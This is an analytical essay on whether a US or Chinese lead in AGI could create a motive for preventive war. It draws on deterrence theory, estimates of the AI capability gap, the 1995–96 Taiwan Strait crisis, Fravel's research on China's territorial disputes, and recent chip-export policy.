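Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a great power cares about, so the leader could still gain a great deal if AGI let it win conventional wars easily. The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that it would. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, he considers separately whether AGI would win such wars through smarter decisions or through faster ones.

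Smarter decisions help less against an enemy who avoids being predictable. Even a perfect player of rock, paper, scissors wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The plan depended on deception, and it would have failed badly if French and British generals had understood it sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes. AGI might have identified the plan as the best one available, but it would still have been a gamble. Similarly, AGI could find the route through a well-prepared defence that would lead to the fewest losses, but the attacker would still take some.

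Speed might matter more, because AGI could coordinate drones faster than any human commander. But in Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger expects armies to find countermeasures to AGI-controlled weapons too, and to destroy so many of these weapons that replacing them becomes the main constraint. A state with large factories might then hold its own even if its AI models were some months behind.

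Military victory also doesn't guarantee political control. The United States defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger thinks people would resist AGI-written propaganda more strongly once they suspected where it came from. He concludes that a preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers share his view of AGI's limits.

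Fearon is somewhat less dismissive of conventional advantages. He notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and thinks the first state to use AGI well in battle might similarly seize territory that its rival did not consider vital. The ability to disable an enemy's communications while protecting one's own could be very powerful, at least for a while. But he guesses that AGI would mostly favour defenders, because attackers would have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

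CNAS points out that AGI can bring a state wealth or military power only once it does specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The study lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects. The first state to build AGI could end up weaker than before if it lost control of the AI, or if AGI put large numbers of people out of work and political upheaval followed.

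These arguments give good reason to expect a delay between a laboratory breakthrough and a change in the balance of power, but they do not show that the delay would be long enough for a rival to catch up.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead in AI mostly fall between three and nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

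In 2026, estimates of the gap moved in both directions. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier, and CAISI thought the gap was growing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months.

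In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 did worse in a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test with 41 software vulnerabilities, CAISI (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. For a military rivalry, these results are probably more informative than the coding tests.

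Other estimates use percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent by October. Percentage gaps can look small when the leading models all score close to the maximum. At the end of November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

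Three to nine months is a reasonable range for released models. The comparisons are weak evidence about unreleased models, which could matter most in a crisis.

### Whether the gap would close

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the global total at about 74 percent. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. More computing power allows larger models and more experiments, and would let a country run more AI researchers if AI took over the research.

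AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead of a few months much more valuable. Suppose the leader's AI makes research ten times as fast, and the rival reaches the same point seven months later. By then the leader has done research that would have taken 70 months, or almost six years, at the old pace. The two countries' capabilities therefore differ far more than a seven-month lead suggests.

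Chinese companies have several ways to keep up, including distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation, smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware as ways around China's shortage of computing power. Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and loopholes in export controls, though as an American AI company it has a commercial interest in stopping both.

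Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capabilities too. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Today's small gap may therefore depend partly on American companies selling access to their best models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish capabilities that China develops itself from those it derives from the United States. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Similarly, if the leader in an intelligence explosion kept its best models inside the company, rivals could not learn from their outputs.

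Spies could still help the rival catch up, but perhaps not fast enough. A commenter discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen at an ordinary human pace, so a rival would not copy a hundred times faster just because the leader was progressing a hundred times faster than normal. This is convincing for know-how and manufacturing but less so for the AI itself, because a thief who copied the model's files would get most of its abilities at once. The rival would then need enough computing power to use them, and China's shortage would be a serious handicap.

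Copying is thus a good reason to expect the gap to stay small while progress is gradual and companies sell their best models, but a much weaker reason to expect this in the case people fear most, a secret and very fast intelligence explosion.

### When AGI could break deterrence

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, agree with Fearon that nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first, but they are less sure that deterrence would survive. They argue that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger if it does not, whoever wins.

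Nuclear deterrence would fail if one power could use AGI to disable another's arsenal, because it could then threaten a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation. Goldstein and Salib discuss a few ways this might happen. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could use better sensors to find nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. AGI might also hack the systems that transmit launch orders. An assassination could delay retaliation in a country like the United States, where only the president can order a launch.

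They give several reasons why such an attack might fail. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple technology, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network. Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous and seawater limits how far useful signals can travel. Countries would also respond to the threat, perhaps by letting more people order a launch or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A desperate state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent.

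These measures would preserve deterrence by making an accidental nuclear war more likely. A state might then attack an AI programme to avoid relying on such dangerous defences, even if it was confident they would work. Fearon's argument does not rule out this motive.

### Whether the defences would be ready in time

Many of Fearon's countermeasures take time, and a fast intelligence explosion might not leave enough. OpenAI gives an example in a paper on AI and international security. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, each decade would bring a century's worth of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's service.

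Fearon acknowledges that time lags could matter, especially for conventional forces. But the attacker also needs time to build its equipment. A design for a better submarine detector is useless until the attacker has made thousands of detectors and spread them across the oceans, and the rival might notice. The rival can also take some defensive measures quickly, such as dispersing mobile launchers or keeping some bombers in the air.

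Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software needs no new factories. A rival that had not air-gapped its command systems before the leader's breakthrough might not get another chance to do so. Fearon notes that the damage from such an attack would probably be temporary, so the leader would have to follow it by attacking physically or overthrowing the rival's government. Timing therefore weakens his case most for a country with a small or poorly protected arsenal, since a large and varied one would probably survive long enough to be adapted.

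### Subordination without a disarming strike

A leader might not need to defeat its rival's nuclear forces. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country could get a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

The argument depends on how growth behaves after AGI. If both economies grow by 30 percent a year and one is seven months behind on the same path, the leader is always about 17 percent larger, a gap too small to count as subordination. But Davidson also considers superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose an economy takes four years to double, then two years, then one year, then six months, then three months. With the same seven-month lead, the leader is 1.5 times as large as its rival after seven years and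 about three times as large nine months later. Growth cannot accelerate forever, but it might accelerate for long enough to leave the rival far behind.

More cautious forecasts imply slower change. RAND's growth modeling suggests that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. A country that grew that much faster than an equal rival would be about twice as rich as the rival after 20 years. At the other extreme, Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible and would leave other economies far behind within a decade (*The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness). If two economies started equal and the leader grew by 30 percent a year while its rival grew by 3 percent, the leader's would be about ten times as large after ten years.

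Fearon answers that a richer country still could not invade a nuclear-armed one. North Korea supports his point, since its government is secure even though the country is poor and has little influence. But a great power would want to avoid that position, because it would lose most of its influence abroad even if it were never invaded.

Goldstein and Salib expect the loser of an AGI race to suffer a milder form of subordination even if deterrence holds. The loser could still defend its territory, but a rival with AGI would have the advantage in proxy wars, where nuclear threats are not credible. If the United States lost, it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

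Fearon also expects AGI to make it easier to spread distrust inside a country and weaken its government, though he considers total control of public opinion fanciful. A leadership that feared losing power might worry about this more than about a larger foreign army.

### How much of the preventive motive survives

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons but wrong about the economy, most of the lagging state's motive for open war disappears, but much of its motive for sabotage remains. The state could still lose markets, allies and influence, perhaps for a very long time, but a nuclear war would be far worse.

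By the earlier estimate of when a limited attack is better than waiting, a government that was 80 percent sure of being subordinated, and thought this as bad as nuclear war, would accept up to a 67 percent chance of escalation. If it thought nuclear war ten times as bad as the economic subordination it faced, the limit would fall to about 4 percent. If it also put the chance of subordination at 20 percent, the limit would be only 1 percent.

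Missile strikes on data centres in a nuclear-armed country would probably exceed those limits, but covert cyberattacks, theft of AI models and restrictions on chips might not. A state could repeat these measures for years, and each use would carry some risk of starting a larger conflict.

An economic decline would also usually leave more time to respond. The weaker state could copy the technology, find allies or bargain for a share of the gains while its nuclear weapons protected it. But if growth accelerated as sharply as in Davidson's argument, the weaker state might have only months before the gap became too large to close. With a much larger economy, the leading state might also eventually develop the missile defences and submarine detectors that Fearon doubts anyone could build. A weaker state that expected this would fear for its deterrent and again have a motive for open war.

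## Whether fear of losing Taiwan for good counts as a preventive motive

A government can fear a permanent loss without expecting a rival to dominate it. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese leaders worried that Taiwan, which they claim as part of China, was moving towards independence and that they might never be able to reverse it. They fired missiles into the sea near the island to stop that move. Of the three US–China crises of 1995–2001, this one fits least well with the claim that neither side was trying to prevent a lasting disadvantage.

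### From Cornell to the carriers

Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war moved its government there. The United States has had only unofficial relations with it since 1979. In May 1995 President Clinton agreed to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, attend a reunion at Cornell University. Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, attributes the decision to pressure from Congress, which had voted for the visit 360–0 in the House and 97–1 in the Senate. A month before Clinton agreed, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that such a visit would be inconsistent with unofficial relations. Lee's speech on 9 June, which ADST's *Taiwan vs. China Saber Rattling Over the Third Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2015) calls "somewhat provocative", worsened the dispute with China.

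China recalled its ambassador, suspended talks on arms proliferation and human rights, and from 21 to 23 July fired six missiles into the sea about 90 miles north of Taiwan. It wanted the United States to rule out further visits by Taiwan's leaders and to sign a new joint communiqué opposing independence. Washington offered private assurances much like those earlier presidents had given. A summit in New York in October did not settle the dispute, and in November China held larger exercises just before Taiwan's legislative election.

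The biggest display came in March 1996, before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election on 23 March. China fired three missiles on 8 March and a fourth on 13 March. One target zone lay 20 to 30 miles from Keelung, a major port. According to *Show of Force* (Scobell 1999), about 40 ships, 260 aircraft and 150,000 troops took part in that month's exercises.

Defense Secretary William Perry wanted to send an aircraft carrier group through the strait. His colleagues preferred something less provocative, and on 10 March they agreed to send two groups to the wider area. The *Independence* went to waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* had orders to sail slowly from the Persian Gulf and never got close. Lee won the election with more than half of the vote, and no side fired on another.

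### The case that it was about sovereignty and credibility

On one reading, China was defending a territorial claim and the United States its reputation. Ross's study mostly supports this. He thinks China used force to change American and Taiwanese policy, while Washington wanted to show China and its own allies that it would keep its commitments. American officials had little desire to defend Lee's diplomacy, and some had come to think the White House had helped cause the crisis by breaking its pledges to Beijing.

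They did see a reason to act now rather than later, because they thought that if the United States did nothing, China would go further next time and cause a more dangerous crisis. But this reasoning was about China's opinion of American resolve, which sending two carrier groups could change within days, and hardly about the growth of Chinese power.

China also took care to avoid a war. In March it sent a senior official, Liu Huaqiu, to Washington to say that it planned exercises and missile tests and would not attack. Scobell concludes that Chinese leaders never planned to go beyond a show of force. American officials believed Liu's assurance, though Scobell still sees a real danger that either side could have misread the other.

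Qian's memoir presents the affair largely as a broken promise. Suettinger, who handled Asian affairs on Clinton's National Security Council during the crisis, notes in *Of Successors, Memories, and Guidance* that Qian leaves out a warning Christopher says he gave about the strength of feeling in Congress. The memoir is good evidence that Chinese leaders felt deceived, but poor evidence about the March 1996 missile tests, because Qian's account stops at the New York summit.

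The outcome also suggests that face mattered. In Shanghai in 1998, Clinton became the first president to say publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, though Ross finds that this did not change actual American policy. In *The Stability of Deterrence in the Taiwan Strait* (2001), Ross went further and called unification "no more than a demand for face", since China had already met its main strategic and nationalist aims. But he thought China would still fight to prevent formal independence, which was a separate aim.

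### The case that China saw a closing window

Chinese officials usually treated the Cornell visit as part of a pattern. The United States had already sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992 and upgraded its protocol for Taiwanese officials in 1994. A leading Chinese expert described the visa as the latest step in a trend that could end in a declaration of independence. Xinhua, the state news agency, warned in a commentary of a "domino effect" in which one country after another would recognise Taiwan.

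Support for independence also rose in Taiwan, from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994, according to figures in Fravel (2008), *Power Shifts and Escalation*. Democracy let voters act on that view, and China had until each election to influence them.

The most telling evidence is a change in China's grounds for using force. The existing grounds were a formal declaration of independence and foreign intervention. Scobell reports that senior generals helped to add a third, the "purposeful perpetuation of a state of division", which included deliberate delay in talks with Beijing. A government that expected time to bring Taiwan back would have had little reason to treat delay as a cause for war. (Some specialists doubt the reports of how aggressive the generals were in this crisis, and this detail comes from an unnamed source.)

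This was an odd window, however, because China could not have taken Taiwan by force even in 1996. Perry said publicly that it was unable to invade. China could still frighten Taiwanese voters and make American support for Taiwan look risky, but it feared that even this would stop working if Taiwan became a recognised state with American backing.

The small model of preventive war shows why such a weak position would lead to missile tests rather than an invasion. Suppose Taiwan is worth 10 to China, and China has a 20 percent chance of taking it now and none later. War is then worth 2 minus China's losses from fighting, while peace is worth at most 1. China should fight only if those losses are less than a tenth of what Taiwan is worth, and losses in a war with the United States would surely have been greater. Firing missiles into empty sea brought far smaller losses and might slow the trend.

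The sovereignty and preventive readings are therefore compatible. Sovereignty explains why China cared about Taiwan, but China had cared just as much in 1985. It acted in 1995 because it feared that Taiwan was drifting away for good.

### Fravel's pattern

Fravel found this kind of timing in many of China's territorial disputes. He examined 23 disputes between 1949 and 2005. China used force 16 times, in six of the disputes, and offered concessions in 17. It seized less than 3 percent of the disputed land.

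Fravel's explanation rests on a state's bargaining power, which depends on how much of the disputed land it holds and how well its forces can fight across all of it. When an opponent improves its position on either, the state becomes more pessimistic about diplomacy and more willing to use force. It may seize land, or it may attack only to show that it will not give up its claim. Fravel describes the result as "strong preventive motivations". The effect should be greater when the land matters more and when the government faces other threats at home or abroad.

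The 1962 border war with India illustrates this. That spring and summer, India set up 70 new posts in disputed areas, some behind Chinese positions. China was recovering from a famine and faced unrest in Xinjiang and a possible attack from Taiwan. Mao told colleagues that a counterattack would stabilise the border. China attacked in October and again in November, then withdrew from the land it had occupied in the offensive.

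Two earlier crises over Taiwan itself help test the theory. The first began on 3 September 1954, when China started shelling Jinmen, an island just off its coast held by Taiwan's Nationalist government. The United States had been sending Taiwan more fighter aircraft and was discussing a defence treaty with it. In July Mao had told China's leaders that they must find some way to prevent the treaty. This is close to a textbook case of a closing window, because a formal alliance would make Taiwan much harder to recover. The shelling did not prevent the treaty, which the United States and Taiwan signed in December. China captured another group of coastal islands, the Dachens, in early 1955.

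A preventive motive explains the 1958 crisis less well, because the decline in China's position explains its preparations to attack better than the date it chose. The United States had planned to base nuclear-armed missiles on Taiwan, and China's talks with Washington had stalled. China began preparing to attack in January. But Fravel accepts that Mao chose August partly to rally the public behind the Great Leap Forward, his campaign for very rapid economic growth.

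Fravel also looks at cases where a crisis could have developed but did not. In July 1999 Lee described relations with China as "special state-to-state" relations, and in 2002 his successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of "one country on each side" of the strait. Both times the United States quickly repeated that it did not support independence, and China did not use force. These cases are useful evidence because the provocation from Taiwan was similar to the one in 1995 but the American response was different.

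### Where the pattern is weak

The theory's biggest difficulty is measurement. Fravel acknowledges that local military balances are hard to measure, and he compares China with its land neighbours by total military personnel. Historians have to judge from documents and memoirs whether China's position was declining at a particular moment, and a historian who already knows that China attacked can usually find something that had been getting worse.

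In 1995–96, neither factor in his definition had changed dramatically. China held no part of Taiwan before or after the crisis. The F-16 sale affected the military balance, but most of the decline he describes was political, involving public opinion, Lee's diplomacy and American gestures. He allows for political acts, but a decline based on them is easier to claim and harder to disprove.

Fravel calls the 1995–96 crisis a borderline use of force, since China never attacked Taiwan, and includes it because the missile tests "effectively blockaded" two ports. But Ross reports that the tests did not interfere with shipping. In 1999 China held large exercises and repeatedly flew military aircraft across the middle of the strait, yet Fravel counts no use of force that year. Neither case would count under a stricter definition, while a looser one would also include 1999, making it a smaller version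 of the 1995–96 crisis instead of a crisis averted.

He says a decline cannot explain three of his other cases, the assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, and he considers the evidence on the occupation of Mischief Reef in 1994 indeterminate. A decline can therefore explain at most 12 of the 16 uses of force. Those 12 include China's expansion into land disputed with India from 1959 to 1961, when by his own account China was gaining at India's expense.

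China has not always used force when its position weakened. It did not respond militarily to the F-16 sale in 1992, and it lacked the navy to respond when South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from some of the Paracel Islands in 1959. A weakening position therefore seems to give China a reason to consider force, but whether it acts depends on what it can do and what it would lose by acting.

*China's Gambit* (2023) offers a rival theory, in which China decides whether to coerce by weighing the costs against the importance of the issue. It treats Taiwan as a "core interest" over which China is especially willing to coerce. This helps explain why so many of China's uses of force have involved Taiwan, but it is less helpful in explaining their timing, because Taiwan's importance changed little between the calm 1980s and the 1995 crisis.

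Fravel's theory has explained events since its publication reasonably well. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, found that China kept a low profile in its island dispute with Japan until 2010. China escalated after Japan detained a Chinese fishing vessel that year, and again after the Japanese government bought three of the islands in 2012. This assessment is Fravel's own, but he could not have fitted the original theory to events that had not happened yet.

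### Losing one territory and losing everything

In the usual theory of preventive war, a state fears that its overall position is declining. Fravel applies the same logic to a state's fear of decline in one dispute. A state can lose ground in one dispute while growing stronger overall, as China did over Taiwan in 1995. The table applies the four signs of a preventive motive to each kind of fear.

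| Sign | Fear of losing Taiwan for good | Fear of American dominance in general |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders speak of the future balance of power | Yes; they described a trend towards independence | Little; one general boasted that China could now retaliate against a nuclear threat |
| No apology or payment could meet the demand | Mostly; China wanted limits on future policy, though public statements later satisfied part of this | No; China's demands were about Taiwan |
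| The target is the source of the rival's growth | Partly; China aimed to reduce support for independence, but destroyed nothing | No |
| "Now rather than later" | Yes; Taiwan's elections set the timetable | No; China's forces were improving |

If "permanent disadvantage" includes the loss of one territory, China had a preventive motive in 1995–96, and the claim that past crises lacked one is false. If the term covers only a change in overall power, the 1995–96 crisis does not contradict that claim. Levy's definition supports this narrower meaning because it makes power the main issue, whereas the main issue in 1995 was Taiwan.

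The distinction between losing Taiwan and losing overall power also affects whether a promise can work. If the United States had broken its assurances about Taiwan after 1996, China would have noticed and could have fired more missiles, with better forces each year. This gave American officials a continuing reason to keep their word, which made the commitment problem manageable. They kept it in 1999, when Clinton telephoned Jiang Zemin and postponed a military mission to Taiwan. A state that lost its overall power would have no such means of punishing a broken promise, so the commitment problem could be much worse over AGI.

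Some Chinese leaders may have seen less of a difference between losing Taiwan and a general loss of power. Unification is tied to the Communist Party's legitimacy, so losing Taiwan might have threatened their hold on power. Scobell writes that an independent Taiwan backed by the United States would also have been a direct threat to the mainland. He quotes Chinese military researchers who called the island an American "chess piece" for containing China, although they published this in 1998, after the crisis. But without Taiwan, China would still have had its nuclear weapons, its growing economy and its independence. China's intervention in Korea in 1950 is closer to a case of fear about overall security, but it falls outside Fravel's data because China was not claiming territory there. China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which he attributes mainly to fear of Soviet and Vietnamese expansion,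 is outside the data for the same reason. His pattern therefore cannot show how China behaves when it fears a general loss of power.

### If the two fears combine

In the 1990s China could expect its military position over Taiwan to improve even if Taiwanese opinion moved away from it. Ross, in *Navigating the Taiwan Strait*, thought the United States could deter an attack for decades as long as Taiwan did not declare independence. Some analysts now think time has turned against Beijing more broadly. Air University's *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard* lists 13 strategic, political and economic factors and concludes that waiting more than one to three years would leave China worse off on 11 of them. FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) warns that such pressure could push Beijing into a reckless gamble, but says deterrence and ways for China to back down could prevent one.

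Kavanagh disagrees. In *How China Will Squeeze, Not Seize, Taiwan*, she argues that China regards unification as a "historical inevitability" and will probably keep up gradual pressure short of war. China's caution in 1996 supports her view, but that caution was easier for a government that expected to grow stronger.

An American lead in AGI could remove that expectation. If Chinese leaders believed the United States would soon be able to defeat any attempt to take Taiwan, they would have a reason to act before the lead became decisive, even if they did not expect American AGI to threaten China's own independence. They might then attack Taiwan rather than a data centre.

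## Whether Washington and Beijing fear a lasting AI lead

A preventive motive depends on what leaders expect, whether or not they are right. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than later events justified, and his officials looked for ways to stop it. A government could likewise overestimate the danger of a rival's AGI lead, or it could overlook a real danger and do nothing. So even if Fearon is right that an AGI lead would not be decisive, we can't predict from that alone what the American and Chinese governments would do.

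### What leaders believe and what is true

In RAND's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the actual speed of AI progress matters less for peace than what decision-makers believe about it. AGI may never let one nuclear power disarm another, but a government might still attack if it thought its rival would soon be able to disarm it.

Mueller adds that belief can give leaders a reason to use force, but they must also decide that force is worth the risk. A Chinese leader could expect the worst from American AGI and still not attack for fear of nuclear war.

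The risk of a preventive attack also depends on exactly what leaders believe about AGI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports the main finding of Burdette and Demelash's study, which later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025). According to that finding, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. A leader could easily hold some of these beliefs without the others. One who thought AGI would make the United States much richer, but that China could copy it within a year, would have little reason to attack.

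### Kreps on the period before AGI

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important may be coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what they would fight over.

Kreps builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, others may be unable to tell whether its actions are defensive, so they assume the worst and arm in response. Kreps thinks AI makes this problem worse because progress is mostly hidden in datasets, software and private computer clusters, and because the leading companies may not do what their governments want. She compares the situation to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through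 repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps therefore argues that a fast race to AGI might be safer than a slow one, as long as rivals can follow it through published test results and how much computing power is in use. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because companies and countries afraid of losing will cut corners on safety.

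Kreps's solution also leaves the commitment problem unsolved, since it deals only with misunderstanding. In the small model of preventive war, both sides know the odds exactly, and the declining side may still fight. If China could see that the United States was six months from a decisive lead, China would have more reason to act. Openness calms a rival when the truth is less frightening than what the rival imagined. Kreps also admits that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy for this reason.

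Kreps also assumes a longer timetable than most, with AGI 15 to 30 years away. Mueller expects it no earlier than the 2030s, and Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues write that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A shorter wait would mean fewer years of uncertainty but also less time to build the openness that Kreps relies on.

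According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear. So far, both governments have acted more in line with the second possibility.

### Washington since 2022

The best early evidence that the United States wanted a lasting lead is a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on 16 September 2022. Sullivan said that Washington had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

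Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also restricted the help Americans could give Chinese factories in producing advanced chips. The department said it acted because China was using such technology for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. In April 2023 Sullivan described the controls as "tailored" and denied that they were a technology blockade.

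Neither the speech nor the controls show that Washington feared AGI in particular. Sullivan spoke more than two months before ChatGPT's release, when few senior officials discussed AGI in public, and he also named biotechnology and clean energy as especially important technologies. But he was plainly thinking about the future balance of power, since he wanted a larger lead than the United States needed at the time.

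Since then, official language about AI has become much more competitive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects several examples. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and described victory as "imperative" for the United States and its allies. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

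American policy has been less consistent than this language. The Biden administration tightened the chip controls in 2023 and 2024. But in December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the money. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newest chips, but the H200 was far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

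A government that expected the first AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one in exchange for a share of the revenue, and reluctant to let companies publish their best models. Yet Kreps notes that the AI Action Plan endorsed open-weight models, which Chinese laboratories can download. Officials who support such policies may see winning mainly as a matter of sales, technical standards and ordinary military strength.

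The May 2026 summit in Beijing also gives little sign that the White House was preoccupied with AGI. Su (2026), a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, expected Trump to concentrate on "Beef, Boeing, and Beans". CNAS reports that Trump and Xi Jinping did discuss AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. That is more attention than AI would have received a few years earlier, but it looks more like managing a shared problem than trying to stop a rival before it was too late.

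Views in Washington differ. Some officials and advisers probably expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, and they could gain influence quickly in a crisis. For now, the evidence shows that the US government strongly wants to stay ahead, but it shows much less clearly that the government fears the consequences of falling behind.

### Whether chip controls are a mild form of prevention

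The October 2022 controls probably reflect a preventive motive, because they share several features with preventive war. They target a source of China's future strength, and no apology could have persuaded Washington to lift them. They also work best if the United States acts early, since China will depend less on foreign equipment once it can make its own.

The main objection is that states have long kept military technology from their rivals without coming close to war. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet Union for decades. A state may deny a rival useful technology simply because supplying it would be foolish. Sullivan went further in his speech, because he wanted the American lead to be as large as possible, whatever China did with a particular chip.

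The export controls are evidence of a preventive motive, but not of a strong one, and they do not show that Washington would use force. The controls cost American companies some sales, while a missile strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. A government therefore needs only a mild worry about a rival's future to restrict chip exports, but a much stronger fear to bomb anything.

Controls can make the United States less likely to attack, because they are a less drastic way to protect its lead. They may also make China more likely to attack. If they work, they reduce China's chance of catching up, and they are also a sign that Washington wants it to stay behind. Beijing would then find it harder to believe a US promise not to abuse an AGI lead.

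### What Beijing says about containment

Chinese leaders have said openly that Washington wants to hold China back. The day after the October 2022 controls, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" (遏制、围堵、打压) of China. He rarely criticised the United States by name in public, so the remark drew wide attention.

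Xi connected this complaint to technology in a phone call with Biden in April 2024. According to the Chinese account, he said that if the United States insisted on containing China's high-tech development, China would not "sit back and watch". The warning left unclear what China would do.

These statements are good evidence that Beijing sees a preventive motive in American policy, but weaker evidence that Beijing has one itself. Xi complained that the United States was slowing China's rise, and a rising state normally has reason to wait. He did not say that China would soon lose its last chance to resist American power.

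Beijing's requests also suggest that it expects to keep growing. Su sums up China's aims for the May 2026 summit as trade, technology and Taiwan. On technology, he lists easier export controls as an aim, along with better market access for Chinese companies. This is what a government would ask for if it thought more foreign technology would help it catch up. If it expected American AGI to end the contest within a few years, it would have more reason to ask for limits on what American companies were building. (Su is a scholar and was writing before the meeting, so Chinese negotiators may have raised other matters.)

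### What China is trying to build

China's government has treated AI as a priority for years, and its 2017 national plan set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country can pursue that goal without racing to build a single system that outperforms people at everything.

The difference was clear when the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. In its headline, Xinhua summarized Xi's priorities as self-reliance and an orientation towards applications (坚持自立自强，突出应用导向). That August, the government's "AI Plus" (人工智能+) plan aimed to bring AI into factories, hospitals and offices, with AI agents and AI-enabled devices involved in more than 90 percent of the relevant uses by 2030.

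CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a changing mixture of all four. It finds that AGI is "moving up the priority list" in Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government policy.

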